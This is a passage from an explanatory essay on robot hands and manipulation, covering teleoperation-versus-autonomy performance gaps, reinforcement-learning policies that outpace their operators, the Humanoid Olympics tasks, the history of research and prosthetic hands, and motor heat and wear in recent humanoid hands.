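| Bare hands | 10 | 100% | 360 |
| Remote operation | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Robot alone | 80 | 52% | 23 |

The person gets about six times as much done with bare hands as through the robot (360/57), which is the hardware gap. The software gap is about 2.4 times (57/23.4). Multiplied together, they give the whole shortfall of about 15 times. On these numbers, the robot's owner should address the hardware before the policy.

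That advice is unreliable because both gaps depend on the operator's rate of 57 successes an hour. If a better headset cut the operator's time to 30 seconds per attempt, successes would rise to 114 an hour, the hardware gap would halve to about 3.2, and the software gap would double to about 4.9. The policy would then look like the bigger problem, even though neither it nor the robot had changed.

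The formula also counts a failure only as lost time, so it understates failures that cause damage, such as breaking an egg. Many published comparisons don't include results for a person operating the robot remotely. Epoch AI, for example, rates autonomous robots on their success rate and their speed relative to a human, which measures the total shortfall but not how much of it is due to the hardware.

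In DexWild, people wearing gloves recorded demonstrations 4.6 times as fast as teleoperators did, which roughly indicates the size of the hardware gap. The figure compares recording speed rather than speed on a timed task, and the gloves may have slowed their wearers a little.

### Chores by remote control

Willow Garage showed its PR2 robot tidying a room under remote control in a video that Eric Jang dates to 2008. The PR1, an earlier prototype built at Stanford, did similar housework, also under remote control. In *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), Jang, then a roboticist at Google, found it sobering how little seemed to have changed in the twelve years since.

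Jang also thought such videos made robots look more capable than they were. One showed Stretch, a simple telescoping arm on an upright post (not the Boston Dynamics warehouse robot of the same name), opening a clothes dryer and taking out the laundry. Jang suspected that the robot's camera could not see inside the drum, in which case an operator could still take out the laundry but would have serious trouble checking that the dryer was empty, as would a policy. His own dryer has a door that swings the other way, close to a wall, and he was sure that the PR2's base would stop it from opening that door. An operator's success in one house is therefore weak evidence that the same person and robot would succeed in another.

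Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in October 2024. According to Understanding AI, people were almost certainly controlling them, and the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software wasn't. That seems right for one evening of handing out drinks, but that is too short to test how well the hardware wears.

In a footnote to *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson recalls working in 2008 on a robot with a cable-driven hand of 22 degrees of freedom on one arm and a big two-finger gripper on the other. Controlling the complicated hand was "crazy hard", as was keeping its cables at the right tension, and he used the gripper for most remote work. Because the operator and the robot were the same, this is an unusually direct comparison of two hands, but it mostly shows that twenty extra joints are of little use to a person who has no good way to command them. A policy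 that could command them might have worked better with the complicated hand.

### What the operator's controls take away

An operator who sees each movement late learns to move a little, stop and check. The time lost grows with the number of corrections a task needs, and ordinary tasks need many. Jang filmed himself opening a packet of dates and counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills in 36 seconds, including changing his grip when it slipped and prying at the seal with his thumb knuckles. If each skill needed one check and the picture arrived 0.3 seconds late (a hypothetical delay), he would lose about four seconds. A real operator would probably lose much more, because acting on old images makes each movement less accurate, which adds corrections.

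Missing force feedback is harder to attribute, because the cause may be the robot or the operator's controls. If the robot has no fingertip sensor, a policy will lack that information too. If the robot measures contact well but the controls can't press back on the operator's hand, the loss affects only the operator, because a policy can read the sensor directly.

Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, adds poor depth perception to the list. He says operators move slowly and overcorrect, so the robot learns from someone struggling with a controller. Rudin led the 2021 work that taught simulated four-legged robots to walk in minutes, and he now runs Flexion, a company that sells training in simulation as the alternative to remote operation. But his description of operators matches what others report, including people who rely on remote operation.

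People who work through a simple device without these losses do rather well. In 2016, for example, a hook beat more complicated machines at household chores to win Cybathlon's arm-prosthesis race. Its wearer moves his shoulder to pull a cable, and in designs that close when the cable tightens, a harder grip requires a harder pull. He gets a crude sense of force with no delay, and he sees the object directly. Motorised hands with more joints usually take their commands from muscle signals in the forearm and give the wearer much less feedback. A body-powered hook is therefore close to a remotely operated gripper with a perfect link.

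One race is weak evidence, though, because the winner's skill and practice may explain the result as much as his device does. Most people with one prosthetic arm also have a healthy hand that can do the fine work while the hook holds things still, but a robot with two grippers does not. The result supports the view that the link between operator and robot greatly reduces performance, but it is much weaker evidence that two hooks could replace two hands.

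### Policies that beat their operators

When he issued his challenge in September 2025, Holson wrote that a robot can only perform as well as its human operator. This is about right for a policy that only copies demonstrations, because it copies the operator's hesitations too, but not for one that goes on to practise.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a test on four fiddly jobs: driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The engineers adapted their large general model to each task and then froze it. They had already trained an add-on to compress what the model extracts from the camera images into a short summary, the "RL token". A small network, the actor, receives that summary and the movement *ã* that the large model proposes, and outputs an edited movement *a*. Another small network,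 the critic, learns from a person's success and failure labels to estimate how good each movement is. Training then pushes the actor to maximise

*Q*(*x*, *a*) − β‖*a* − *ã*‖²

where *Q* is the critic's estimate, *x* is the summary together with the robot's own joint readings, and β sets how strongly the actor is held to the large model's proposal. Small edits keep the robot from flailing about while it learns.

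The method rewards speed because a success after *T* time steps is worth γ*ᵀ*, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, for example, a success after 66 steps is worth 0.52 and one after 146 steps is worth 0.23. Imitation does not discount for time, so a policy gets full credit for reproducing an operator's pause.

In the last stage of inserting the Ethernet plug, the trained policy took a median of 66 steps, the operators 146, and the model before practice 228. *RL Token*, the accompanying paper by Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, gives the model's rate as 50 commands a second, so these times are about 1.3, 2.9 and 4.6 seconds. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every operator demonstration in the data. Training took two hours, of which only 15 minutes was robot data.

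On one machine, the policy went from being 1.6 times slower than its operators to 2.2 times faster in an afternoon. Judging the machine by the operators' times would have underrated its speed by a factor of at least 2.2. The figures come from the company and cover a stage lasting a few seconds. The operators were recording training examples rather than racing, and may well have gone faster if asked.

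Practice helped less with the screw stage, where success rose from 20% to 65%. The screwdriver's tip is about 10 cm from where the gripper holds it, so a tilt of one degree moves the tip by about 1.7 mm, more than half the width of the screw's 3 mm thread. The wrist cameras also give a poor view of the contact. The experiment changed only the training, so it doesn't show whether a firmer grip on the handle would have helped as much.

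*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on a wider set of tasks. Its robots folded towels and boxes, poured, bowled, loaded and emptied an orange juicer, pushed a block into position, and unscrewed something with a LEAP Hand. The policies first copied human operators, then learned from their own attempts, mostly in rounds of training between sessions on the robot. A person pressed a key when an attempt succeeded, and most tasks included a small penalty for each time step to encourage speed.

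Plain imitation averaged 45% success with flat camera images and 68% with three-dimensional ones. The rounds of retraining raised success to 92%, and a short final stage of practice on the real robot brought it to 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts. On several tasks the robots were also as fast as skilled operators or faster. The true failure rate may still be above zero. For the task with 250 successes in a row, the usual statistical rule puts the upper limit on that rate at about 1.2%, assuming that conditions stayed the same.

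An operator's rate is therefore a minimum for what the machine can do, provided the operator sees only what the robot's sensors see, so the hardware gap calculated from that rate is a maximum. In the invented example, suppose practice brought the robot working alone to 30 seconds per attempt and 99% success. It would then achieve about 119 successes an hour, twice the operator's rate, and the software gap would be less than one. The hardware could account for at most a threefold loss, half the loss calculated from the operator's time.

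Most teams measure the software gap in the conditions they trained in, so they underestimate it for most other settings. A human operator can handle an unfamiliar sock, but Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's policies might fail with a different sock, table or lighting, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data. Even the policies that scored 100% in Lei's study dropped to about 90% when the surroundings or the physics changed and they weren't retrained. That is still impressive, and one of the study's juicing robots served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

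### The Humanoid Olympics

Holson chose his fifteen tasks to expose the weaknesses he saw in remotely taught robots. Operators got no force feedback at the wrist and no sense of touch, and they could do little with robot fingers except open and close them. Their precision was perhaps 1 to 3 cm, which he blamed on the remote control more than on the policies. An entry had to be an uncut video at normal speed, showing a general-purpose robot working by itself, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken.

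Physical Intelligence completed ten of the fifteen tasks. Scientific American's count of eleven includes the orange that the robot peeled with a metal tool. On average, the policies got 72% of the way through a task. Since 52% of attempts succeeded, the failed ones got about 40% of the way. According to Understanding AI, the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. Given that speed and success rate, a person would complete roughly 8 to 19 times as many tasks in an hour.

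Physical Intelligence does not give its operators' times, so we can't tell exactly how much of that shortfall comes from the gripper and the controls. In the sock task, the robot learned to turn a sock inside out from 176 successful examples, which made up around eight hours of data. If the operator was handling socks for all eight hours, each one took about 2 minutes 45 seconds, while a person with bare hands needs well under half a minute. Most of the robot's slowness on this task may therefore come from the limits that the gripper and the controls put on the operator. The company says the shape of the gripper made the task difficult.

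Holson had expected some tasks to need force sensing, and he had thought that turning a sock or handling a key would take a hand with many fingers. After the results came in, he wrote, "I was wrong on all those counts," in a passage that the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprinted.

Holson's second list, published in January 2026 in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, also names the tasks left over from the first. One is a self-closing push door, which should be easier than the pull door that Physical Intelligence's robot had already passed through. The others all test the hands. They are the dress shirt, the orange peeled without a tool, and a version of the key task in which the key drops into one hand and the robot must get it into the lock using only that hand. Physical Intelligence's robot had picked its key up from a table and used both grippers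 to turn it round. Simple grippers did far better than Holson expected, but the tasks they left undone are mostly ones where a hand's shape and size matter.

In April 2026, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) relayed a claim that Xingdong Era, a Chinese robotics company, had peeled an orange with a robot hand and no tools, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence. The short news flash gives no success rate, and the claim needs confirmation. If it holds up, the limit was in one company's gripper and not in robot hands generally.

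Some of the new tasks are harder because they are long. Holson gives robots 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover, which implies that it took him about four and a half. Others require fingers that move independently, such as sorting five playing cards while holding them or finding page 67 in a paperback. Holson describes current robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer", and patience helps less with the new tasks.

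Catching a thrown egg leaves a remote operator almost no time to react. The thrower has to stand at least three feet away, and an egg thrown from there at 2 m/s is in the air for less than half a second. If the operator sees it 0.2 seconds late and needs another 0.2 seconds to react, there is almost no time left to move the robot's hand and draw it back as the egg lands. The robot therefore fails the operator test, which makes the hardware gap infinite, even though a fast enough arm may be capable of the catch, since engineers have built robots that catch balls under automatic control. Demonstrations by remote control can't teach the catch, so whoever wins that medal will probably have to train the policy in simulation or let the robot practice on real eggs and break many of them.

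## Why humanlike hands rarely left the laboratory

Simple grippers left several of Holson's tasks undone, most of which people can easily do by hand. Engineers have built robot hands for such work since the early 1980s. Some were quick, others were strong, and one survived a hammer blow. Yet Brooks writes that no humanlike hand has inspired a design that reached real-world use. He means robot hands, since people who have lost a hand do wear humanlike prostheses. His claim is nearly correct for robots up to 2023.

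### Thirty years of research hands

| Hand | Joints | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Salisbury, early 1980s | 9 | 12 cables, electric motors behind the wrist |
| Utah/MIT, mid-1980s | 16 | 32 cables, air cylinders outside the hand |
| DLR Hand II, about 2000 | 13 | electric motors inside the fingers and palm |
| Shadow, early 2000s | 24, of which 20 move independently | 20 pairs of cables from the forearm |
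| Robonaut 2, 2010 | 12 | 16 finger motors in the forearm, pulling cables |
| Awiwi, about 2010 | 19 | 38 motors in the forearm, pulling cables through springs |

Kenneth Salisbury built his robot hand to test his calculation that three fingers with three joints each could turn an object to any orientation. A number of laboratories used copies of it to study grasps. Stephen Jacobsen, John Hollerbach and their colleagues at Utah and MIT wanted a more general research tool, with a thumb and three fingers fast enough not to limit the experiments. Its air cylinders took up far more room than the hand itself, which suited a laboratory bench better than the end of an arm, and it stayed in research as Salisbury's had.

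A cable can pull but not push, which explains the cable counts in the table. To hold a finger still with no slack, the controller needs a set of tensions, all above zero, that cancel out at every joint. No such set exists with only one cable per joint, so a finger with *n* joints needs at least *n* + 1 cables. Salisbury used the minimum, four for each three-jointed finger. This made control harder, because a cable then affects several joints and moving one joint means adjusting all four tensions. The Utah/MIT hand had one cable to bend each joint and another to straighten it. It was easier to control, but it took 32 cables where 20 would have been enough, and each extra cable could stretch or snap.

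The German aerospace centre DLR avoided long cables in its Hand II by putting the motors inside the fingers and palm. The gripper maker Schunk sold a related hand, mostly to laboratories. DLR went back to cables for Awiwi, a later hand that became part of its research robot David. In Awiwi, two motors pull each joint in opposite directions through springs, and the joint stiffens when both pull harder. The springs also store energy, which let the fingers reach about 3,500 degrees a second.

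NASA and General Motors wanted Robonaut 2 to work beside astronauts, using the same tools. According to Pei, its fingertips could press with about 2.25 kg, or 22 N, and the hand could carry more than 9 kg. That is slightly more fingertip force than makers now claim for hands with twenty motors in the palm and fingers, because Robonaut's motors were in the forearm, which has more room. The robot flew to the International Space Station in 2011 and was used there mostly for trials, such as flipping switches on a test panel. It developed faults after NASA added legs, and returned to Earth for repair in 2018. Part of the technology reached factories in a glove with motor-driven cables that strengthens a worker's grip.

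Only the Shadow Hand became something like a standard product, and its customers were researchers. Its London maker tried to copy the movements of the human hand as fully as it could.

### DARPA's cheap, tough hands

In 2010 the US military's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Autonomous Robotic Manipulation, which included a hardware track, ARM-H. A military-grade robot hand then cost about $50,000 on average, according to New Atlas, which is a lot for a tool that has to handle explosives. The aim, according to Assembly Magazine, was to cut the manufacturing cost to a tenth or less of that of the multi-fingered hands on the market. DARPA expected to save money by using fewer parts, larger production runs and less precise components, with sensors and feedback making up for the lost precision. Levine later made the same trade-off with cheap arms.

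The teams designed their hands around a list of tasks that included unlocking a door with a key, unzipping a backpack, cutting a wire, writing with a marker, drilling a hole, switching on a flashlight and lifting a cinder block. iRobot, Harvard and Yale worked out that five motors were the fewest that could do all this, and built a three-fingered hand called iHY with five. *A Compliant, Underactuated Hand for Robust Manipulation* (Odhner, Jentoft and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works. Each finger has one motor that closes it by pulling a single cable. A soft spring at the base of the finger gives way first, so the finger stays straight as it swings in. When its lower half meets the object, the stiffer rubber joint in the middle bends and wraps the tip around it. The gears can't turn backwards under load, so the hand held a 22 kg weight with almost no current and little risk of overheating.

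The design also limits damage in accidents, because each finger sits on a magnetic base and comes off in a collision. The team drove the fingers into a table without damaging them. In an autonomous test, an overhead depth camera found the middle of an object, the hand moved there, and the fingers closed with a recorded motion. The hand picked up every object except a ballpoint pen in at least about 19 of 20 attempts. The camera located the pen badly, and the hand picked it up in 12 of 20.

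Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico worked with Stanford on a less minimal hand, which Salisbury helped design. It had four identical fingers with three joints each. The fingers also attach by magnets, so a user can replace a broken one without sending the whole hand for repair. Defense Media Network puts the price at roughly $800 per joint, or $10,000 for the hand in low-volume production. The team complained in *Mechatronic design of an integrated robotic hand* that decades of designs had left very few hands that anyone could buy.

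A third entry, from Meka Robotics and the research institute SRI, used hobby motors and sheet metal. Its joints contained electrostatic brakes, which let one motor do several jobs. Aukes, Heyneman and colleagues (2014), in *Design and Testing of a Selectively Compliant Underactuated Hand*, found that locking joints this way made a hand much harder to pull off an object. Kemper, in *ARM-H*, recalls that his team's hand did the tasks faster than its rivals but did not advance to the next phase, he guesses because it looked more fragile.

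By 2013 DARPA could announce that it had succeeded in lowering the price of a hand. RoboticsTomorrow's *DARPA's Low Cost Hand Hardware* (2013) gives a figure of as little as $3,000 each in batches of 1,000 or more. A first customer would have had to spend about $3 million to get that price, and had good reason to hesitate because the hands were dexterous "when controlled by a skilled operator". At the evaluation, Kemper moved a copy of the robot arm with his right hand and set the finger forces with a slider from a music controller in his left. He writes that working out how a robot would do this on its own was to be someone else's job.

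Three of iHY's designers, Lael Odhner, Leif Jentoft and Yaroslav Tenzer, founded RightHand Robotics. They first sold researchers a three-fingered hand descended from iHY, then moved into warehouse picking with a suction cup set between the fingers. Meka's co-founder Aaron Edsinger later co-founded Hello Robot, which makes Stretch, the telescoping robot that took laundry out of a dryer. Stretch has a two-fingered gripper. Sandia National Laboratories offered its hand design for licensing on its *Sandia Hand* page, but the design does not appear to have become a standard product.

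### A Rubik's cube in a Shadow Hand

OpenAI tried to solve the control problem with the Shadow Hand, the most complicated hand on sale. It first trained a policy in simulation to turn a block in this hand, without using its touch sensors. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a harder task. An ordinary program computed which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn them with one hand without dropping the cube.

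The main advance was in how the team varied the simulation. In the earlier project, engineers had chosen by hand how much to vary friction, weight and other properties. Now an algorithm began with a single simulated world and widened the range of each property as the policy improved. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 g. Because the policy couldn't handle so many worlds by memorising one, it used its memory of recent events to adapt to the cube during the first few moves. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones.

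In each test, the hand started with a solved cube and tried to carry out a fixed scramble of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, which is as hard as solving the cube. Each row of the table covers ten attempts on the real hand.

| Training | How the policy knew the angles of the faces | Half the scramble | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Ranges widened automatically, over months | sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
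| Same policy as above | cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The 20% is a rough figure, because two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The policy was more reliable at individual moves, since completing 43 in a row one time in five takes a success rate of about 96% per move. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told MIT Technology Review that turning the parts of a Rubik's cube is much harder than turning a whole cube.

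OpenAI also spent much effort keeping the hand working. Cables snapped often enough that the engineers built a system to detect breakages as they happened. Enlarging a pulley at the wrist reduced the strain on the cable there and more than tripled its life, and better tensioners made the finger cables last five to ten times as long. The engineers moved the wires for the tracking lights inside the fingers because the wires were wearing out, and found that setting each motor's torque limit by hand was the best way to prevent breakages. Shadow's staff helped strengthen parts that kept failing. OpenAI's account supports the view of Alex Irpan, then a Google robotics researcher, who wrote in his commentary on the result that "robot hardware is terrible to work with".

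Repairs and improvements to the hand could make a policy trained for its earlier state less reliable. When OpenAI's engineers put their 2018 block-turning policy back on the hand about a year later, it averaged 4 successful turns in a row, down from 19. They blamed changes made to the hand and the simulation in the meantime. A policy trained with their new method averaged 32. OpenAI later closed its robotics team, and the cube-solving hand remained a demonstration.

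### Breakage and price

The OpenAI hand is the strongest evidence that fragility kept humanlike hands in the laboratory. Even with unusual resources and the maker's help, the laboratory had to watch constantly for broken cables, which few factories would tolerate. *ORCA* (2025), the paper on the hand whose joints dislocate before they break, goes further and suggests that hardware may limit dexterity more than software does. Awiwi and iHY are evidence against fragility as the explanation, since both were built to withstand impacts and neither came into wide use. That evidence is inconclusive, though, because a hand that survives a hammer blow may still fail after months of ordinary grasping, which frays and stretches cables.

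Price did matter in research. A laboratory that has paid more than $100,000 for a single Shadow Hand will be careful with it and try fewer things. The survey chapter *Robot Hand Design* (2026) describes how research changed after cheaper hands arrived. The Allegro went on sale in 2012 at about $16,000, and more than 200 papers have cited the LEAP Hand, which is cheaper still.

Lower prices did much less to spread robot hands outside research than within it. The Allegro cost a fraction of what a Shadow Hand did, but was still a laboratory instrument eleven years later. The ARM-H hands were even cheaper, at least on paper. High prices probably delayed the spread of robot hands mainly by limiting the number of people working on how to control them.

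### Contact models and touch

Before machine learning took over, a program that moved an object within a hand usually planned the motion from equations. Akkaya and colleagues point out that this takes exact models of the hand and the object, and that the robot typically carried out the plan without checking the result. The equations are hard to work with because a finger can push on an object but not pull it, and because, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) explains, they change form every time a finger touches the object or lets go.

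Each of a hand's five fingertips can be off the object, stuck to it or sliding along it, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations at any moment and 243¹⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible sequences over ten moments. Small position errors can also produce large forces. If a stiff fingertip that gives way by only 0.1 mm per newton meets the object half a millimetre early, it will press 5 N harder than planned, which is at least a quarter of the force a typical robot finger can exert.

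The ARM-H hands support this explanation well. They could do the tasks on DARPA's list when a person worked the controls, so the hardware was good enough and the missing part was a program. Robonaut 2 fits the explanation less well. Astronauts could control it directly with a headset and gloves, which needs no contact model, but it still remained an experiment. iHY avoids the problem for simple grasping. Its two-fingered grip has a stiffness of about 0.4 N per millimetre, so an object half a millimetre out of place changes the force by only 0.2 N, and a recorded closing motion is enough. The need for exact models was therefore an obstacle mainly to moving objects within the hand.

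The Rubik's cube experiment supports the view that poor touch sensing held humanlike hands back. With sensors inside the cube, the policy managed half the scramble six times in ten. With cameras alone it did so only twice in ten, since the fingers and palm hid much of the cube. The sensors supplied information that a person would get through their fingertips. But some hands did have decent touch sensors. Odhner and colleagues cast cheap barometer chips into the rubber of iHY, 114 of them by the layout they describe, each sensitive to about the weight of a gram. The sensors worked, but they didn't create a market for the hand. No established program could make much use of the readings.

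Odhner and colleagues also attribute the problem to how designers work. Designers who start from a principle, such as copying the human hand or being able to apply any force in any direction, end up with a dozen motors or more, because the principle gives them no reason to leave anything out. The resulting hands are heavy, expensive and fragile, so their owners are afraid to experiment freely. This persuasively explains why iHY has five motors. But the Shadow Hand, the most thorough copy of the human hand, outlasted iHY because its buyers were researchers who wanted a hand that could attempt anything.

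### Nobody to sell to

A factory that can do a job with a gripper has no reason to buy a hand. The later careers of the ARM-H designers fit this. They knew how to build a good multi-fingered hand, but when they looked for paying customers, they ended up selling suction and two-fingered grippers.

Most bomb-disposal robots still carry a claw, even though the military had the money for something better. Soldiers needed to open bags, turn keys and cut wires at a distance, and claws were bad at it. Philip Heermann, a senior manager at Sandia National Laboratories, said that existing hands could cost more than $250,000 and that troops needed one priced for wide distribution. By 2013, there were several tough hands at a plausible price.

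The most likely reason is that a soldier would have had to control three or four fingers remotely, on a machine that is already slow to operate, whereas a claw needs only one command. If so, the lack of autonomous control and the lack of buyers are hard to separate, because most customers would want a hand only once it could use its fingers by itself, and improving one thing at a time was unlikely to work. iHY was cheap, tough and sensitive but had no program to use its fingers fully. OpenAI had the beginnings of such a program but ran it on a hand that was neither cheap nor tough.

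Humanlike hands have since become easier to obtain. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that a manufacturing lag can't explain the present shortage of results, because anyone can buy a hand. It also argues that the field's results come from just four hardware platforms.

### Hands for people who had lost one

Prosthetic hands did reach users. In the 2000s, when DARPA was funding research on better artificial arms, the most sophisticated existing ones cost $90,000 on average, according to Physics Today. In 2007 the Scottish company Touch Bionics began selling the i-limb, a hand with a separate motor for each of its five digits, and other makers followed. Thousands of people have worn such hands.

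These products had most of the faults that supposedly kept robot hands in the laboratory. They were expensive, needed regular servicing, and gave the wearer little or no sense of touch. But they had a person to control them. The wearer looks at a cup, moves the arm to it, picks one of a few preset grips and closes the fingers, so no program has to plan the contacts. They also had buyers, since insurers and health services pay for many prostheses, and wearers, unlike warehouse operators, have reason to value a hand that looks like a hand.

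The sales of prosthetic hands suggest that price and missing touch were not absolute barriers, and that control and demand are likelier explanations. They are weaker evidence that humanlike hands are good tools, because a hand with five or six motors and preset grips can hold a bottle or a fork but can barely move an object between its fingers. The prostheses that sold were humanlike in shape much more than in dexterity. Odhner and colleagues noticed that the ARM-H task list overlapped with standard tests for prosthetic hands, since both mostly involve opening things and using basic tools.

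Some designs have since moved from prosthetics into robotics. The American company Psyonic developed the Ability Hand, one of the models in Mandi and colleagues' simulations, as a prosthesis for amputees.

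## Strength, heat and wear in the hands of 2025 and 2026

A robot hand in a warehouse would have to close thousands of times every day, whereas someone who wears a prosthetic hand can rest it when it gets hot and send it away for repair. Several companies now sell hands with about twenty motors for this work. Users complain that these hands overheat or break, and both problems stem from the size of the motors.

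### Why a small motor is weak

Halving every dimension of a motor cuts its mass to an eighth. Its torque also falls to an eighth if σ, the magnetic pull per unit of rotor surface, stays the same, so small motors would produce as much torque per kilogram as large ones. *Everyday Finger*, an MIT design study by Castro Ornelas, Cantú and colleagues (2024), uses an engineering table's σ of 0.2 bar, or 2 N per square centimetre of rotor surface, for a good motor without active cooling.

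In practice σ shrinks with the motor, because of heat. Suppose a motor keeps its proportions as it gets smaller, and its surface must stay below a certain temperature. Call its size *s* and the current through each square millimetre of its copper *j*. The copper produces heat in proportion to its volume and the square of the current, and the surface sheds heat in proportion to its area:

heat produced ∝ *j*² × *s*³

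heat shed ∝ *s*²

At a steady temperature the two are equal, so *j* ∝ 1/√*s*. The force on the copper is proportional to *j* times its volume, and the torque is that force times the radius:

torque ∝ *j* × *s*³ × *s* ∝ *s*³·⁵

Halving a motor's size therefore cuts its torque to about one eleventh and its mass to one eighth, so each kilogram of motor gives about 30% less torque. The rule assumes that the magnetic field and the share of copper stay the same at every size. Real small motors usually do somewhat worse because insulation and the air gap take up proportionally more room. Twenty motors in one hand also heat each other.

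Castro Ornelas and colleagues estimated how strong a finger has to be from recordings of the forces people put on tools in 30 everyday jobs. They calculated the torque that each joint of a three-fingered hand would need for the same jobs. The most demanding ones took 0.86 N·m at the base of the finger and 0.65 N·m at the middle joint. They estimate that a motor with a rotor 20 mm across and 10 mm long gives 0.15 N·m, which is enough with gears of 6:1 or 7:1. Halving that motor to fit more of them into a hand would reduce its torque to about 0.013 N·m. It would need gears of nearly 70:1 to do the same work, and its reflected inertia would be four times as high.

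The team's finger met every target for torque and speed and is slimmer than a person's. But the knuckle, which has to hold the motors, is 36 mm wide, over the 22.4 mm limit they took from human measurements. Four such knuckles side by side would measure 144 mm, against about 90 mm for four human ones. The team built a hand with two fingers and conceded that the design might not suit a hand with five.

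Muscle scales down only a little better than a motor. Its pull is proportional to its cross-section, so a half-size muscle gives an eighth of the torque at an eighth of the mass. Its larger advantage is that it pulls harder, producing roughly 20 to 30 N per square centimetre of cross-section, ten times or more what the motor gets from each square centimetre of rotor. Muscle also needs no gears and repairs itself, and blood carries away its heat.

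Muscles also tire, and most people can hold their strongest grip for only a few seconds. The human pinch and grip strengths quoted are for such brief efforts, so it is unfair to compare them with what a motor can sustain all day. Motors can also exceed their sustained torque for a while. Heat rises with the square of the current, so a finger that grips for a quarter of the time can use about twice the torque of one that grips continuously. A fingertip force of 15 N therefore means little unless the maker also says how long the hand can sustain it.

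### Five ways to drive a finger

The most direct way to drive a robot hand is to put a motor and a small gearbox at each joint. Heat is usually the first limit on these hands, because the motors have to keep working even when the hand is only holding something still. The Wuji Hand has 20 such motors and weighs under 600 g, and Pei reports its maker's claim of more than 300,000 grasps. *Ruka-v2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source hand from New York University, reports that the Wuji Hand throttled its motors after about 40 minutes of continuous running in internal testing. That figure comes from a competitor, and the time would depend heavily on what the fingers were holding.

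In a linkage hand, a motor typically drives a screw, the screw pushes a rigid rod, and the rod bends two or more joints together. Rods don't stretch and the screw can push hard, which helps explain why Pei describes these hands as stiff, strong, durable and cheap. But the linked joints can't move independently, and most of these hands have only six motors. The screws and the pins between the rods carry the whole load, so they are the parts most likely to wear, which would show first as looseness at the fingertip. DexLink, a recent academic design, shows that linkage hands can have more independent movement. Its designers report 20 joints driven by 16 actuators, at 320 g and under US$400.

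The forearm motors that pull the cables of a tendon-driven hand can be larger than finger motors and stay clear of collisions, but the cables eventually fray or snap. According to patent analyses that Pei cites, Tesla's Optimus V3 has 25 actuators in each forearm for a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, and routes the cables so that their length changes little as the wrist bends.

Lin, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, tested how much cables (tendons) add to a hand's strength. They built a tendon-driven hand that weighs 800 g and costs under US$600, and a LEAP Hand, which has a motor at each joint, using the same motors. They bent a finger on each hand and pulled against it until it slipped or gave way by more than 15 degrees. The tendon-driven finger held 15.29 N and the LEAP finger 8.67 N. When both hands held a 5-pound (2.3 kg) dumbbell for an hour, the tendon-driven hand drew about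 half the current, which means roughly a quarter of the heat in the windings.

Lin and colleagues attribute the hand's endurance to the cables' mechanical advantage and to their friction, which acts as a brake and holds part of the load. But the friction also keeps light fingertip forces from reaching the motors, so the hand loses some of its ability to sense force. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the LEAP Hand, because the team replaced its usual motors with a model that costs a quarter as much.

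They also had both hands grasp and release a plush toy for an hour, and joint errors stayed below 0.01 radians. But they calculated the errors from sensors in the motors, so this test can't rule out slack. If a cable stretches between the motor and the finger, the motor can reach its target while the finger falls short. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by building small magnetic sensors that clip onto the joints.

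Hybrid hands use cables for the strong closing movement and put small motors or rods in the palm for spreading the fingers and moving the thumb. Pei sees a clear shift to this layout among the products of 2026. Xiaomi's hand, for example, has 26 motors for 21 degrees of freedom. The extra motors probably help keep the cables taut. A hybrid's cables can still wear and its palm motors can still get hot, but each is under less strain than in a hand that relies on it for every movement. Combining the two adds weight and complexity. One research hand with five forearm motors for grip and ten palm motors for fine movement weighs 1.4 kg.

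Hydraulic hands push fluid into small cylinders at the joints. At 70 bar, a piston 6 mm across pushes with about 200 N, far more than any motor of that size could. The seals are the likely weak point, because a leak reduces force and makes a mess. The pump also has to fit somewhere else on the robot. Sanctuary AI's 21-DoF hand works this way, with miniature valves. DexCo, a soft hydraulic hand from a university laboratory, has a reported fingertip force of 34.4 N, about twice what makers claim for most hands with twenty motors, though still less than a person's pinch.

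### From rated cycles to working days

A leading hand's rated cycles would last 30 to 60 days in a warehouse if the work strained the hand as much as the maker's test did, but the strain may well differ.

Load has the largest effect on how long a hand lasts. Engineers estimate the life of a ball bearing as inversely proportional to the cube of its load. If a whole hand followed the same rule, the 30-day hand would last about 15 days at loads 26% above the test load and about eight months at half the test load. Gears and cables follow different rules, but they also wear much faster under heavier loads.

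Bench tests may also leave out what breaks hands in use. Lin and colleagues write that contact becomes the main cause of failure as people use hands on a larger scale, because rigid fingers pass every knock straight into the joints. A robot hand in a warehouse hits the sides of bins, twists under off-centre parcels and picks up dust. A test may also count a hand as working until a part breaks, while its owner may want to replace it sooner, once the fingers are too loose for small items.

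A hand's estimated life can change by a factor of two depending on what counts as a cycle. Castro Ornelas and colleagues aimed for gears that last a million cycles, which they took as two years of work at 60 pick-and-place movements an hour, 12 hours a day. That is about 525,000 movements, so they seem to have counted two cycles for each. If a warehouse pick also uses two cycles, the 30 to 60 days become 15 to 30. Hands also last longer in slower jobs. A home robot working at that pace makes 720 movements a day, so a 300,000-cycle hand would last seven to fourteen months, depending on whether each movement uses two cycles or one.

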